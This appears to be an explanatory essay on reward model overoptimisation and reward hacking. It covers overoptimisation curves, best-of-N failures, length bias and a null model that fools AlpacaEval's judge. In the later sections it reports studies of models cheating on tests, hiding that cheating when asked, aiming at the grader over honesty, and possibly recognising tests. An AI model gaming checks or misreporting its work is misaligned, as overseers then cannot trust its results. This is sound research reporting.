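According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI attributed this to a reward model it had built to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, which gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on those outputs, which spread the habit. A closer match between reward and generation would not have helped, because the models were already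 writing what the reward model scored highly.

### How true quality rises and then falls

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect by letting one large reward model play the part of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its verdicts, optimised against the proxies, and tracked the large model's score as the true reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gain in true reward:

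best-of-N: d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β reflects the damage from the proxy's errors (this β is not the strength of the KL penalty). The constants differ between the two methods and also depend on the sizes of the reward model and its training set.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The peak is at d = α / 2β for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With made-up constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-N peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. If no two answers tie, best-of-N has a KL divergence of log N − 1 + 1/N, so the best N is about 150. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4, and by 55 the whole gain has disappeared. The decline can't be detected from the proxy's score, which keeps rising.

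Direct alignment algorithms also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4's win rates, used in place of the true reward, followed the same hump. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-N shape, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the experiment does not establish the hump's exact form.

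When the penalty was weak, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1B model overoptimised almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO hardly overoptimised, perhaps because IPO targets a fixed margin and doesn't reward wider ones.

Within each model size, implicit reward accuracy had no visible relationship with win rate, and for DPO and SLiC, training loss predicted win rate no better. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that ranking accuracy can rise while win rate falls.

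### Dropping the reference model when training is online

SimPO has no KL penalty, and it mostly works without one when trained on a fixed dataset. Çağatan and Akgün, who derived its reward from reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, found that the same objective often led to overoptimisation when the policy trained on its own answers. Their further tests suggest that the entropy bonus is part of the cause.

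Pythia 1B trained stably at a low learning rate and beat its fine-tuned starting point. It did about as well with the bonus set to zero, so the bonus did not keep it stable. The bonus shrank over time in stable runs and grew in failing ones. Çağatan and Akgün then reversed its sign, so that training favoured a more concentrated policy. The 1B model stopped overoptimising, even at the higher learning rate where it had failed before. The 2.8B model did not improve stably with any setting they tried, so reversing the sign does not work in general. A very tight limit on the size of each update didn't fix the 2.8B model either.

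A KL penalty, unlike an entropy bonus, compares the policy with a reference model. Suppose the policy has drifted towards a strange answer, giving each token a log-probability of −1 where the reference model gives −6. A KL penalty of strength β reduces the answer's reward by 5β per token. An entropy bonus depends only on the −1, so it is the same for the strange answer as for a sensible one with equal probability under the policy.

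On this evidence, SimPO's results are a poor reason to drop the reference model in online training, where no fixed set of preference pairs limits how far the policy moves. The finding still needs to be tested on tasks other than summarisation. Çağatan and Akgün also tried Anthropic's dialogue data, but could not get even DPO to work reliably on it.

### More attempts can give worse answers

Best-of-N needs no training, yet it has the same weakness. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores 99% of answers correctly. The remaining 1% are worthless answers that it scores above everything else. If the quality of the other answers is spread evenly, the results are:

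| Answers drawn | Chance that a worthless answer wins | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 |

Quality peaks at 0.82 when best-of-N chooses from nine or ten answers. Training matched to best-of-N could make quality worse, because a transformation like InfAlign's gives most weight to the top-scoring answers, and the worthless answers are among them.

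Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this can happen in general. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the base model's answers. Let C measure how much more often a good comparison policy writes its answers than the base model does. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, best-of-N falls short of the comparison policy by at most

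C × log(1/ε) / N + ε × √N

The first term shrinks with more draws, because a good answer is more likely to be among them. The second grows, because more draws also include more of the rare answers that the reward model overrates. In the example, ε is 0.1, so at N = 100 the second term reaches 1, which is the whole range of quality. This roughly matches the table.

Even with the best N, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas an ideal method could achieve ε. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger. In practice nobody knows the best N, which can vary between prompts.

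Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to draw from the distribution

π_ref(y | x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − λ) / β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The procedure estimates λ from N answers. It then goes through a second batch, accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. This is the best policy when the penalty is the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. In the example with β = 0.1, it would return a worthless answer about 4% of the time and reach an average quality of 0.82, however many answers it drew.

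The two penalties differ most when a high score is rare. An answer's weight grows in proportion to its score under the χ² penalty but exponentially under the KL penalty. Suppose every answer scores 0 except one faulty answer, which scores 1 and has a probability of 1 in 10,000. With β = 0.1 in both formulas, the best policy returns the faulty answer 69% of the time under the KL penalty and 0.1% of the time under the χ² penalty. A larger β would fix the KL version here, but Huang and colleagues point to an earlier proof that in some cases no value of β achieves the best possible guarantee.

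They also compared Best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, using an imperfect reward model and several base models. Best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's score for the chosen answers kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy did not fall in this way. It still needs a sensible β, and the ideal value depends on the reward model's error, which is usually unknown.

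### Length, and judges that can be fooled

Length is the best-known feature that policies exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* measured how well an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward. Length predicted reward best for the smallest model and for runs with a strong KL penalty. The paper's proposed explanation is that a policy with little capacity, or one kept close to its reference model, learns the simplest pattern in the preference data first.

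Penalising length in the training objective raised length-corrected win rates, but it did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Models could evidently exploit other features too. SimPO divides its reward by response length, which likewise removes one weakness of the reward but leaves the raters' other biases in the data.

Judges also have weaknesses, which matters because automatic benchmarks supply most of the evidence that matching helps. In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues showed that a "null model", which returns the same fixed text whatever the instruction, could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. The best SimPO model in the original experiments reached 72.4%. The researchers had designed the fixed text, which answered no question, to confuse the judge about which part of its prompt was the answer.

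Nobody suspects SimPO or DPO of this, since neither trains against the benchmark's prompt. But they may still have a milder version of the problem, because GPT-4 rated the answers in the original UltraFeedback pairs and a version of GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2. A method that follows the labels more closely will therefore tend to score higher with the judge, even where the labels and the judge share a mistake. Human votes are a partial check, but few comparisons between methods include them.

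NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the related point that loopholes in tests for AI agents make comparisons between models unfair, because a model that follows the intent of the instructions scores lower than one that exploits the loopholes.

### KL penalties, early stopping and ensembles

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move along the curve on which quality rises and then falls. It does not change which answers the reward model overrates, and the right penalty strength is hard to know in advance. In Çağatan and Akgün's online runs, the 2.8B model was severely overoptimised at KL divergences that the 1B and 6.9B models tolerated.

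Early stopping works if the developer can tell when quality peaks. Training loss and reward accuracy don't show this, so the developer needs new judgements from people or from a scorer that wasn't used in training. Shi and colleagues' entropy signals are an easier substitute, but they behaved differently with different losses. Even when training stops at the peak, the reward model limits how good the output can be.

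Reward ensembles combine several reward models to try to improve the reward. Suppose three models each overrate 1% of answers, independently of one another, and training uses the lowest of the three scores. The ensemble then overrates an answer only if all three models do, which happens for one answer in a million. If all three overrate the same 1%, the ensemble is no better than a single model. Reward models that learn from the same raters probably share many errors, so the real benefit should lie between these extremes. Lambert and Calandra cite work in which ensembles partially reduced overoptimisation.

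### Checkable rewards and cheating

A program that checks answers isn't biased towards long or flattering text, but it is still a stand-in for quality because it checks whether the work passes particular tests, not whether it is good. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for passing such a check without doing the task as intended.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early report from an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks for agents, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported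 that the UK AI Security Institute had tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked.

A faulty checker does not always teach a model to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tried many variations of reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable checks. The models learned to exploit the checks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes samples. This limit also suggests that the problem gets worse as models become more capable, since a stronger model finds more exploits to begin with.

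### Models that aim at the grader

Besides particular exploits, a model can learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to separate the two. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. If the copies' behaviour then differs in line with the grader's supposed preferences, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Stating the preferences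 in the prompt would be less reliable, because capable models sometimes recognise this as a test.

They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of o3 that had no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest with a supervisor or break it and finish the work. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader supposedly rewards finishing | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
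| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On coding tasks, where the documents covered details such as quotation mark style, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preference during training, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. When the documents described conflicting preferences between users and developers, with no grader involved, its choices changed relatively little. A separate model deliberately trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

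A well-matched objective does not protect the late checkpoint. Training had made it very good at following the grader, and its honesty depended largely on its beliefs about what the grader rewarded. Safety training may change this in released models, which the experiment does not test. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training might only update a model's beliefs about what graders reward.

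### Cheating rates in the newest models

The newest models cheat less on tests designed to catch cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the tracker's figures for several more models.

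| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The drop from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is the clearest sign of progress. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, lies entirely below Opus 5's score. The drop from Gemini 3.8 Flash to the Gemini 4 models is larger, but it may partly reflect differences between product lines.

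A low rate could also mean that a model has learned to recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. One would expect these results from a model that adjusts to being graded, though the added line may also have reminded the model to behave.

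On the post's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, but Gray Swan scored them both at 4.1%. Cheating rates evidently depend heavily on the tasks chosen.

Rates of reward hacking also depend on what agents see their teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A rate measured on single agents may therefore greatly underestimate cheating among agents that can read each other's work.
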